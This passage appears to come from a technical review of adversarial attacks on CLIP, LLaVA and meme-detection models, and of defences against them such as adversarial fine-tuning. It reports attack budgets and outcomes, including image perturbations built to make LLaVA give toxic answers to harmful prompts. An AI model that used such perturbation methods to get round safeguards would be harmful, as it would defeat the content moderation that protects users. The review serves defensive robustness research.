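Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch, so the attack must be fast. LEAF tries inserting a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and again keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. In a comparison on a small encoder, this took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, while Charmer, a stronger attack, took 118 seconds. Training with either attack gave almost the same robustness.

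LEAF also rejects any edit that creates a new English word. Removing this rule raised robustness to text attacks from 63.2% to 66.3% but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 72.6% to 65.5%. Clean accuracy before LEAF training was 74.7%. The embeddings of different class names moved closer together as the unrestricted attacks grew stronger. This is direct evidence that training a model to ignore small changes can make it ignore changes of meaning.

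The next table shows results for combinations of ordinary and hardened encoders in the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. FARE is used to harden the image encoder and LEAF the text encoder. The image task is ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 with the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The text task is AG-News, where the model sorts news items into four topics by comparing each item with one picture per topic. The text attack, Charmer, may change one character.

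| Hardened encoder | ImageNet: clean | Attacked image | AG-News: clean | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Only the model with both encoders hardened resisted both image and text attacks, and this also held for two larger versions of CLIP. Hardening one encoder gave the other almost no protection. Each attack altered only one input at a time, and *Robustness in Both Domains* acknowledges that image and text perturbations optimised jointly might still succeed.

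As the number of edits on AG-News rises from one to five, accuracy falls for every model. Undefended CLIP and FARE are close to zero from four edits onwards. LEAF stays ahead at every number of edits, although it trained on only one. Tests on COCO captions, which kept the rule against new words, show how gradual the decline is. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a caption and its attacked version:

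| Edits | Original text encoder | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

LEAF's embeddings moved less after three edits than the original encoder's did after one.

This stability doesn't guarantee correct labels. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a short film review is positive or negative, LEAF with FARE raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 6.8% to 23.2%, still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Hateful-meme detection also has two classes, so a large relative gain there could likewise leave a detector that is easy to fool.

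Random typos provided much of the protection here too. Using one random edit per sentence instead of the search raised robust accuracy on AG-News from 44.5% to 54.4%, about half of the gain achieved with the search.

### Retraining one encoder at a time

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, applied a similar design to Hateful Memes. It attacked CLIP's image and text inputs with FGSM and PGD, then retrained one encoder on attacked inputs while keeping the other frozen. A PGD attack on the image lowered the F1 score from 75.0 to 62.3.

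| Encoder retrained | Input attacked | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| None | Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| None | Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |
| Image | Image | 70.10 | 71.65 |
| Image | Both | 62.12 | 71.76 |
| Text | Text | 68.94 | 72.76 |
| Text | Both | 64.13 | 70.80 |
| Both | Both | 69.89 | 71.39 |

The text attacks lowered F1 by as much as the image attacks, or slightly more, which doesn't support the study's conclusion that the image is consistently the weaker input. No version returned to 75.0, so the results also don't support its claim that retraining both encoders, and only that, achieves complete recovery. Under PGD, retraining the image encoder alone did marginally better than retraining both. Under FGSM, retraining both beat the next best option by almost six points.

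The attacks may have been weak. PGD lowered F1 by less than 14 points here, whereas white-box image attacks usually reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. The recovery after retraining is therefore little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

Rashid and Rivas used a similar design on Hateful Memes and a dataset of suspicious car parts, and also concluded that images are CLIP's main weakness. A change of 1/255 per pixel and a replaced word have no common unit, so any such ranking depends on the budget chosen for each input, and increasing one budget can reverse it. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) tries to make the comparison fairer by applying the same attack and limits to each modality's internal features. It still finds that some modalities are more vulnerable than others, although equal changes to features may not correspond to equally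 noticeable changes in the input.

### Which combinations remain untested

For CLIP, almost every combination of attacked inputs in training and testing has at least one result:

| Attacked in training | Tested on attacked images | Tested on attacked text | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | TeCoA, FARE | TeCoA, FARE | TeCoA, FARE |
| Text only | MMCoA's text loss, LEAF | MMCoA's text loss, LEAF | MMCoA's text loss |
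| Both | MMCoA, MAT, LEAF with FARE | MMCoA, MAT, LEAF with FARE | MMCoA, MAT |

The lack of a joint-attack test for LEAF with FARE matters because the two encoders are trained separately. MMCoA matches attacked images with clean text and attacked text with clean images, MAT matches attacked images with attacked text, and LEAF and FARE match each attacked input with its own clean version. None of the three studies compares these approaches under the same attack. Their text attacks also differ: MMCoA and MAT replace tokens, while LEAF edits characters.

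There is much less evidence on defended meme detectors. Evtimov and colleagues tested no defences, and Aggarwal and colleagues' joint attack paired image noise with a word that had almost no effect. *Rainbow Noise* (2025) tests newer meme detectors with caption edits. None of these studies computes changes to both image and text to attack a fusion model hardened with VILLA. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on both inputs as still underexplored for large vision-language models that answer in free text.

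The studies with computed joint attacks also supply the altered text separately from the altered image. With a real meme, an attacker would need one set of pixel changes that misleads both the text recognition software and the image model. The software might correct some character edits or fail to read them, which would make the attack weaker than in these tests. It might also misread whole words after a faint change to the lettering, which would make the attack stronger.

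## Tests with stronger or different perturbations than those used in training

An attack can differ from those used in training by making a larger perturbation, such as pixel changes of 4/255 against a model trained at 1/255, or by using a new kind of perturbation, as Newsprint was for the meme detectors. Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP lose their protection gradually as perturbations grow, with no sudden collapse at the size used in training. Their protection against new kinds of perturbation varies by kind.

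### Larger budgets against CLIP

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, compared five ways of fine-tuning CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs. They trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested with budgets up to 4/255. The table gives average accuracy (%) on 15 datasets under 20-step PGD. AoS is an earlier method from the same group.

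| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 | 25.4 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 57.4 | 39.7 | 23.4 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| AoS | 61.7 | 43.9 | 26.7 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| Hierarchical fine-tuning | 62.1 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 9.9 |

Each additional 1/255 of perturbation removed roughly two-fifths of the remaining accuracy. At 4/255, every method kept only 17 to 22% of the accuracy it had at 1/255, the training budget. The differences between methods also shrank. Hierarchical fine-tuning led TeCoA by 5.4 points at 1/255 and by 1.5 points at 4/255.

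The true figures are probably lower, because PGD seems to have missed some adversarial examples. Undefended CLIP kept 7.2% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, but 0.1% under AutoAttack in the tests by Xing and colleagues.

### How hierarchical fine-tuning works

TeCoA attacks and trains on one level of labels, such as "horse" against "zebra" and "taxi". Dong and colleagues add the broader categories above each label, which they call superclasses. A horse is also an equine and a mammal. For ImageNet, these categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. One training step works as follows:

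1. The text encoder produces an embedding for the class name at each level, up to five levels above the original label.
2. The program averages the embeddings of all the horse photographs in the batch to represent "horse". It then averages the horse and zebra embeddings to represent "equine", and so on upwards.
3. PGD searches for one perturbation per photograph that raises the classification loss at all levels together. The original label has a weight of 1, the next level 5/6, and the top level 1/6.
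4. The program updates the model to lower the same weighted loss.

The method compares embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which space grows very quickly towards the edge. This suits a tree of categories, which has a few general categories and many specific ones. Additional loss terms keep the general categories near the centre and the specific ones further out.

Dong and colleagues attribute the method's robustness to attacks at several levels. In their ablations, those attacks account for about half of the gain over TeCoA. When they attacked only the original labels and kept the rest of the method, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 was 41.6%, compared with 38.9% for TeCoA and 44.3% for the full method. The geometry seems to matter more than the superclasses. Adding superclass losses in ordinary space raised TeCoA's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 37.6% to 38.2%, while the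 full hyperbolic version reached 42.7%. Their method also trains the last layer of the text encoder, which TeCoA leaves frozen, so some of the gain may be unrelated to hierarchy.

### The price of training at a larger budget

A developer who expects attacks of 4/255 can train at 4/255. Dong and colleagues did this for all five methods:

| Method | Clean accuracy: trained at 1/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Accuracy at 4/255: trained at 1/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
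|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 37.7 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 57.4 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 17.0 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 38.0 | 7.7 | 16.6 |
| AoS | 61.7 | 38.5 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| Hierarchical fine-tuning | 62.1 | 38.8 | 9.9 | 19.0 |

Robust accuracy at 4/255 roughly doubled for most methods, but clean accuracy fell by 15 to 23 points. With hierarchical fine-tuning, robust accuracy rose by 9.1 points and clean accuracy fell by 23.4. If all errors are equally bad, that change is an improvement only when attackers have altered more than 72% of the images the model receives. For the other methods, the threshold is between 65% and 72%. Most services receive far fewer attacked images than that, although an error caused by an attack may matter more to them than an ordinary one.

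Smaller increases in the perturbation budget used for training reduce clean accuracy less. With hierarchical fine-tuning, training at 2/255 instead of 1/255 raised accuracy under 2/255 perturbations from 27.2% to 31.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 9.9 points.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the encoder and the training procedure. Waseda and colleagues trained FARE at 4/255 on an encoder with finer image patches, using ten attack steps where Dong and colleagues used three, and kept 50.3% clean accuracy, though on a slightly different set of datasets. The loss was larger when Dong and colleagues froze CLIP and trained only a small number of added inputs, a technique called visual prompt tuning. Hierarchical fine-tuning at 4/255 then had 28.4% clean accuracy and 13.5% under attack.

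### Captions and answers under larger budgets

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested hardened image encoders inside LLaVA, a model that generates text about images. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures the overlap between a generated caption and several human ones and can exceed 100. The table shows scores on 500 COCO photographs. FARE and AdvXL-H were trained with a perturbation size of 4/255. The last column shows scores under a stronger attack that tries several reference captions and attacks the surviving images again.

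| Image encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| AdvXL-H | 106.33 | 92.06 | 70.91 | 43.90 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |

FARE kept 62% of its clean captioning score at its training budget and 45% at twice that budget. These percentages don't translate into classification accuracy, because a partly correct caption still earns a partial score. Question answering is closer to classification, and FARE's average accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 48.5% to 30.9% at 4/255 and 25.9% at 8/255.

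How hard an attacker searches for a perturbation can matter as much as the perturbation budget. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned all of LLaVA's language model for a second set of models. In that set, FARE scored 46.7 under the ordinary attack at 8/255 but only 35.1 under the stronger attack at half that budget, 4/255. A curve of accuracy against budget therefore applies only to the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack may produce a much steeper curve.

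AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked web images and their captions with a CLIP-style loss, so it combines adversarial and contrastive training. It nearly matched the original CLIP on clean images and was far more robust than FARE at every attack budget. AdvXL-H was pretrained similarly and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, and it did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L despite being larger. Fine-tuning on labelled photographs seems to have reduced both its clean performance and its robustness, much as it reduced CLIP's clean accuracy in the experiments by Xing and colleagues.

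Malik and colleagues also conclude that scale is not enough without captions, because an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did poorly. But that encoder was small and had much less training data. A fair test would need a large encoder trained adversarially on a comparable number of images without captions.

### When the rest of the model is fragile

Adversarial training harmed a LLaVA model that used the original, undefended CLIP encoder. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained the rest of the model on attacked images. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack fell to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and lowered the clean score only from 96.1 to 92.1.

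VILLA has a similar arrangement, because it trains a fusion network on features from an object detector that it doesn't harden. The comparison is loose, since VILLA adds small perturbations to the features, whereas Malik and colleagues attacked the pixels, which can greatly change an undefended encoder's features. But in both cases the later layers depend on the output of the earlier ones, so training them can't restore information that an attack has destroyed.

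Adding a second encoder didn't solve this problem. Malik and colleagues attacked versions of LLaVA that received features from two encoders at once. On COCO at 4/255, AdvXL-G, a larger relative of AdvXL-H, scored 93.2 alone, 64.8 when paired with FARE and 18.1 when paired with the original CLIP. FARE alone scored 61.1. Each pair was about as robust as its weaker member, presumably because the attacker could concentrate on that one. The meme ensemble averages the final probabilities of two networks instead of supplying both sets of features to one model, and nobody computed the *HateProof* attacks against it. An attacker with access to both networks might still exploit the weaker one by making it confidently wrong.

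### Far beyond the training budget

Malik and colleagues also used much larger perturbations, designed to make LLaVA produce toxic text in response to about 1,200 harmful prompts. The table gives the number of toxic answers.

| Image encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |

FARE halved the number of toxic answers at a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times its training budget, but at 128/255 it produced more of them than the original CLIP. That reversal may be partly chance, since the original model's count also varied by 70 across budgets with no clear trend. AdvXLCLIP-L still halved the count at the largest budget, where the changes to the image are obvious.

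### The same budget with a different aim or source

An attack may stay within the training budget and still differ from the attacks used in training. Dong and colleagues argue that models trained on ordinary labels are vulnerable to attacks on superclasses, such as making the model mistake an equine for a vehicle, but their averages show little sign of this. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TeCoA's accuracy fell by 14.6 points on superclasses and 15.0 on the original labels. Hierarchical fine-tuning raised superclass accuracy by 9.9 points both under attack (from 47.2% to 57.1%) and on clean images (from 61.8% to 71.7%), so the attack still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points.

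Robustness also extended to attacks computed on another model. Malik and colleagues made adversarial images with the original CLIP and gave them to LLaVA with the FARE encoder. The caption score was 117.4 at 4/255 and 114.1 at 8/255, almost the same as on clean images. Attacks computed on FARE lowered the score to 35.4 and 19.1. An attacker with access only to the public CLIP would therefore achieve very little against a FARE-hardened system, but one who obtains the hardened weights, or trains a similar encoder, could do much more.

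Hierarchical fine-tuning changes each value in the class prompts' embeddings by at most 0.0002 during training. Dong and colleagues tested it with BERT-Attack, which replaces words. Training on both image and text perturbations gave 41.8% accuracy under this attack, compared with 40.5% for training on image perturbations alone. Clean accuracy also rose by 0.9 points, so adding text perturbations reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the attack by less than half a point. This agrees with the theoretical expectation, because replacing a word changes an embedding by much more than the limit used in training.

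### Other shapes of perturbation

Limiting the change to each pixel value is only one way to bound a perturbation. Other attacks limit its Euclidean length, as VILLA does for its features. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image changes each value by about 0.7/255, which is within a training budget of 1/255. The same length concentrated in 100 values changes each by about 26/255, which is far outside that budget, so adversarial training at 1/255 does not guarantee robustness to it.

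A patch is an extreme case of concentration. An attacker may replace everything inside a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2% of the picture. Writing on the picture also alters a few pixels completely, but it adds meaning too. If someone writes "cat" across a photograph of a dog, it is partly legitimate for CLIP to rate the image as similar to the word "cat". A larger pixel budget in training wouldn't address that, because the problem is how much weight the model should give to written words. Training on small changes might protect against patches or writing as a side effect, but developers can establish this only by testing.

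### Random noise and common corruptions

Undefended CLIP tolerates a good deal of random noise. Malik and colleagues used this tolerance as a defence by adding random noise to every image before an undefended LLaVA processed it. Clean performance stayed largely intact, and performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders. The noise disrupts the attacker's precisely chosen pattern more than it disrupts the picture. It raised the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence also held when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many random samples of it, but Malik and colleagues don't claim it would survive a fully adaptive attack.

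Malik and colleagues report that AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L were more robust to common corruptions, such as blur and compression, than FARE and a similar fine-tuned encoder at every level of severity. This supports large-scale adversarial pretraining over fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that either improves on undefended CLIP. Their summary measure, the percentage drop from the mildest corruption to the most severe, can also mislead. Suppose two models both score 100 on clean images. If one scores 60 under the mildest blur and 54 under the worst, and the other scores 98 and 80, the first has the smaller drop (10% against 18%) even though the second does better at both levels.

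### Twelve combinations of noise on memes

*Rainbow Noise* provides a broader test for meme detectors. It uses PrideMM, a set of 5,063 memes about LGBTQ people and issues, and crosses four changes to the caption with three changes to the image:

- **Caption:** typos, character edits by a method called HotFlip, short nonsense phrases meant to mislead a classifier, and back-translation, which rewords the caption by translating it into another language and back.
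- **Image:** a universal adversarial perturbation, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and AugMix, which mixes several random alterations.

The detectors were MemeCLIP, built on CLIP, and MemeBLIP2, built on a model called BLIP-2. Neither trained on noisy memes. *Rainbow Noise* also adds a "text denoising adapter" to MemeBLIP2. This small network takes the caption's embedding x and outputs:

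y = x + s · g · M(x)

M(x) is a learned correction, s sets its overall strength, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the caption. The gate can close to leave the embedding unchanged when the caption is clear, or open to apply the full correction when the caption is garbled.

The averages below come from the study's 12 individual results for each detector.

| Detector | Clean accuracy, % | Average over 12 combinations, % | Points lost |
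|---|---|---|---|
| MemeCLIP | 74.4 | 71.3 | 3.1 |
| MemeBLIP2 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 3.7 |
| MemeBLIP2 with adapter | 73.0 | 70.9 | 2.1 |

*Rainbow Noise* calls the version with the adapter the most robust of the three because it had the smallest average drop in accuracy. The adapter cut that drop from 4.9% to 2.8% of clean accuracy. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, and the detector with the adapter was more accurate than plain MemeBLIP2 under only three of the 12 combinations. On this evidence, a platform that wants to catch as many hateful memes as possible would have no reason to add the adapter. The adapter may not have made the detector worse either, because the average difference under attack is only about 11 of the 1,003 test memes.

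It is also unclear what the adapter learned, because its training data contained no noisy captions for it to correct. Training it on altered captions, as *HateProof* did with its contrastive meme detector, would test the design better.

Some perturbations lowered accuracy more in combination than they did separately. Back-translation alone didn't change MemeCLIP's accuracy and common corruptions alone lowered it by 2 points, but together they lowered it by 8. For MemeBLIP2, back-translation alone reduced accuracy to 71.9%, but adding image noise raised it to between 73.6% and 74.2%. The study lists two clean accuracies for MemeBLIP2, 75.7% and 76.8%, so differences of a few points between combinations may reflect variation between runs.

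The universal perturbation did not reduce either detector's accuracy when only the image changed. This doesn't show that the detectors resist adversarial images, because the study describes the perturbation as independent of both image and model, which makes it much weaker than an attack computed on the detector itself.

*Rainbow Noise* attributes MemeCLIP's smaller performance drops to CLIP's contrastive pretraining. It argues that when this training has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights is close to zero, so small changes to the image must have little effect on the embedding. This doesn't follow, because a model whose weights have converged can still be very sensitive to its input. White-box tests also contradict it, since changes of 1/255 leave undefended CLIP with almost no accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that CLIP's 400 million image-text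 pairs from the web included many misspelt captions and poor-quality images.

It would have been useful to include detectors trained with a contrastive loss on memes in this test. Mei and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2-VL-7B with retrieved positive and negative examples, and it reached 78.1% accuracy on unaltered PrideMM memes, higher than any detector in *Rainbow Noise*.

### Strong noise against a detector that retrieves warnings

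Strong salt-and-pepper noise reduced InternVL3-14B's accuracy and macro-F1 more with PatMD, the prompting method from *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, than without it, but both scores remained much higher with PatMD. On Hateful Memes, accuracy fell from 76.95% to 75.54% with PatMD and from 68.25% to 67.75% without it. The noise therefore caused about 28 more errors on the 2,000 test memes with PatMD and ten more without it.

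PatMD adds warnings about likely misjudgements to the model's prompt instead of training the model. A language model first describes each meme in a collection at four levels: the broad category, the target, the rhetorical technique and how the meme applies that technique. These descriptions help PatMD choose which warnings to add for a new meme. The study suggests that noise hurts this process because the description depends on fine visual detail. If noise hides the detail that makes a comparison offensive, PatMD may retrieve the wrong warnings.

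The method also raised accuracy from 67.0% to 72.6% on 500 political memes posted in 2025, none of which were in its existing collection. These memes tested a change of topic rather than perturbed inputs, so the result doesn't show whether the method withstands noise or adversarial attacks.

Neither PatMD nor the adapter in *Rainbow Noise* uses adversarial training or a contrastive loss on altered memes. *HateProof* remains the direct test of combining those two defences on memes.

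### Which defences cover which perturbations

In the table below, "covered" means a defence at least halved the points lost to an attack. "Partly" means a smaller reduction, or an improvement on only some datasets. The defended meme detectors have no published clean scores, so their ratings come from comparing their scores under attack with those of undefended UNITER. "Untested" means the studies of a defence didn't include that perturbation, and a dash means the evidence above doesn't support a rating. Patches, writing on photographs and limits on total length have no row for the same reason.

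| Perturbation | CLIP trained on attacked images (TeCoA, FARE) | CLIP trained on attacked images and text (MMCoA, MAT, hierarchical) | Memes: contrastive learning | Memes: VILLA | Memes: both, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pixel changes within the training budget | Covered by most methods, at a high clean cost at 4/255 | Covered | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Computed pixel changes at two to four times the training budget | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
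| Pixel changes computed on the original CLIP | Covered, in captioning | – | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Typos or replaced words in separate text | Not covered | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Computed changes to image and text together | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Blur over lettering, salt-and-pepper noise, Spread | – | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
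| Newsprint, or an added word with noise | – | – | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

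## Why the same defence gives different results on different datasets

On average, the meme ensemble raised UNITER's score under attack by 2.5 points on FBHM and 0.9 on HarMeme, but lowered it by 2.3 on MAMI. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that MAMI's images were too poor for the defences to work, but their evidence is thin. The HarMeme result could be due to chance, and the difference between FBHM and MAMI may have more to do with how well the detector worked without defences. Tests of CLIP provide better evidence on dataset differences because researchers test one trained model on many datasets.

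### Image quality and "bit depth"

Aggarwal and colleagues write that MAMI's images have very low resolution, and cite an average "bit depth" of 4.30, against 9.54 for FBHM and 43.90 for HarMeme. But resolution is the number of pixels in an image, while bit depth is the number of bits that store each pixel's colour. An ordinary colour image uses 24 bits, 8 each for red, green and blue. An average of 4.30 would mean that a typical MAMI meme has only about 20 colours, and an average of 43.90 would mean that most HarMeme memes use a 48-bit format, which is rare outside professional photography. Neither is likely for memes from social media. The numbers can't be compressed file sizes per pixel either, because compression normally brings those well below 24 bits. Aggarwal and colleagues don't define the measure, so it is unclear what it shows about the images.

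Even if "bit depth" does track quality, the results don't follow it. FBHM is in the middle on this measure but had the largest gain in average score. The ensemble also increased the estimated further loss under the stronger attacks more on FBHM than on any other dataset.

Undefended UNITER scored 85 on MAMI, its best result on any of the three datasets, which suggests that the images (or the words on them) contained ample information for classification. This counts against the idea that image quality may matter only below some minimum that MAMI alone fails to reach. Also, VILLA perturbs region features and word embeddings rather than pixels, so it isn't obvious why coarse pixels would stop it from working.

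Aggarwal and colleagues didn't vary quality while holding everything else fixed. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) did something close to this with image classifiers in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They converted MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, to pure black and white, which cut the bit depth from 8 to 1. A training method with a mathematical guarantee then limited the error under attack to 3.0%, compared with 37.7% on the original digits. The result shows that low bit depth doesn't always make a defence fail, though digits are nearly black and white to begin with and the same change would do more harm to a photograph.

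Ding and colleagues also explain how two datasets can be equally easy on clean images and very different under attack. For example, if images consist of 3,072 random values between 0 and 1, a perfect classifier for clean images exists whether the label depends on the first value being above 0.5 or on the average of all the values being above 0.5. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can change the correct answer for about 6% of images in the first case, those whose first value is close to 0.5. In the second case, the attacker can shift every value in the same direction, which changes the correct answer for at least 92% of images.

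### How much could be chance

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For an accuracy of p on n memes, it is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

UNITER's macro-F1 on HarMeme is 78.5, so it probably classifies about 83% of the 354 test memes correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is then 2.0 points, so the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar memes could easily be 4 points higher or lower. On FBHM, with 1,000 test memes and an accuracy of about 64%, the standard error is 1.5 points.

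Macro-F1 is less stable than accuracy when one class is rare. Half of HarMeme's macro-F1 comes from the F1 score for the hateful class, which has only about 93 memes. If UNITER missed about 30 of them and wrongly labelled about 30 other memes as hateful, the standard error would be 2.5 points for its macro-F1 and 2.0 points for its accuracy.

Comparing two detectors on the same memes removes some of this noise, because memes that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. Suppose a defence corrects 60 of UNITER's mistakes on 1,000 memes and introduces 40 new ones. Accuracy rises by 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1000, or 1.0 point. The table applies this calculation to the three datasets, assuming that exactly one of the two detectors is right on 10% or 20% of memes.

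| Dataset | Test memes | Standard error of one accuracy score | Of a difference, if the detectors differ on 10% of memes | On 20% | Ensemble's average change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −2.28 |
| FBHM | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +2.52 |
| HarMeme | 354 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | +0.85 |

The gain on HarMeme is at most half its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The changes on MAMI and FBHM are about 1.6 to 2.5 times their standard errors, which is suggestive evidence of real effects. The evidence that those two datasets differ from each other is stronger, with a gap of 4.8 points and a standard error of 1.4 to 2.0. HarMeme's result doesn't clearly differ from either of the others, so the difference between FBHM and MAMI most needs explaining.

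These estimates are rough. They leave out variation between training runs, and averaging over nine attacks on the same memes reduces sampling error only a little. Aggarwal and colleagues could have run a paired test on their results, since they have each detector's answer for every meme. For the undefended detectors they used the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of results as independent samples and so ignores the pairing.

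### How the meme datasets differ

The three datasets differ in many ways besides image quality:

| | MAMI | HarMeme | FBHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's average change | −2.28 | +0.85 | +2.52 |
| Reported "bit depth" | 4.30 | 43.90 | 9.54 |
| UNITER's clean macro-F1 | 85.0 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| Hateful share of training memes | 50% | about 26% | 35% |
| UNITER's loss to blurred lettering | 1.3 | 10.0 | none |
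| Training memes | 8,000 | 3,013 | 8,500 |

Of the five properties, only the clean score lines up with the gains. The worse UNITER did on ordinary memes, the more the ensemble helped. This makes sense if the defences act partly as regularisers, because a weak detector has more mistakes to correct. But with only three datasets, an irrelevant property has a one-in-three chance of lining up with the gains in one direction or the other, so one match among five could easily be chance.

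Other evidence suggests that the different results on FBHM and MAMI come from something about the datasets rather than about one defence. VILLA's average change was 5.5 points better on FBHM than on MAMI, and contrastive learning's was 7.7 points better, although the two methods work differently. If the undefended UNITER had scored unusually well on MAMI by chance, both defences would have looked bad there, but the other two detectors scored just as well.

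Memorisation may improve a classifier's score on MAMI, because the randomly drawn test memes may share pictures or templates with the training memes. A defence that reduces overfitting would then reduce this benefit. Removing near-duplicates of training memes from the test set and repeating the comparison would show whether this happened.

In FBHM, hateful memes make up half of the test set but only 35% of the training set, so a detector trained on it will tend to label too few test memes hateful. A defence could raise macro-F1 just by making the detector readier to label memes hateful. Suppose a detector finds 200 of 500 hateful memes and correctly passes 440 of 500 harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 61.8. After such a change, it might find 275 of the hateful memes and pass 365 of the harmless ones. It would still be right about 640 memes, but its macro-F1 would be 63.7. Much of the ensemble's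 2.5-point gain could have come from this effect. Recall for each class, or a measure such as AUC that doesn't depend on the threshold, would show whether it did.

Two other features of the datasets explain less. On HarMeme, blurring the lettering lowered all three detectors' scores by 5 to 10 points, but no detector lost more than 1.6 points on MAMI or FBHM. Either HarMeme's labels depend more on the words, or the text recognition software read its lettering less accurately. This sensitivity to blurring helps explain why the attacks did so much damage on HarMeme, but not why the defences worked better on FBHM than on MAMI. FBHM's confounders don't explain that difference either, because they should have made the defences less effective on FBHM.

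### One CLIP model on many datasets

Each meme dataset has its own trained detector, whereas CLIP uses the same weights for every dataset, so differences in its results can't come from differences in training. Dong and colleagues tested TeCoA, fine-tuned on ImageNet, on 15 datasets. Four of them show how widely the results vary under a PGD attack at 1/255. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Classes | Original CLIP: clean | Attacked | TeCoA: clean | Attacked | Share of TeCoA's clean accuracy that survives |
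|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | 10 | 88.6 | 10.6 | 75.9 | 60.1 | 79% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 196 | 52.1 | 0.3 | 26.6 | 13.1 | 49% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 40.1 | 3.0 | 31.7 | 22.7 | 72% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 38.3 | 0.1 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 65% |

TeCoA raised CLIP's robust accuracy on all four datasets, by 50 points on CIFAR-10 but only 13 on Stanford Cars, where it also halved clean accuracy.

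Stronger attacks widen the gaps between datasets. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned SAFT-L on Tiny-ImageNet and tested it with PGD at 4/255. Its accuracy was 43.4% on STL-10, which also contains animals and vehicles, but 0.6% on textures, 0.1% on cars and 0% on satellite images. It averaged 8.65% over 15 unfamiliar datasets, and five datasets of everyday objects accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that average.

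### Similar classes matter more than many classes

With more classes, an attacker has more wrong answers to aim for. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a theoretical argument that adversarial perturbations become easier to find as the number of equally common classes rises. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fair comparison because both consist of similar tiny photographs. Under attack, TeCoA kept 79% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 74% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. This is a modest difference in the expected direction.

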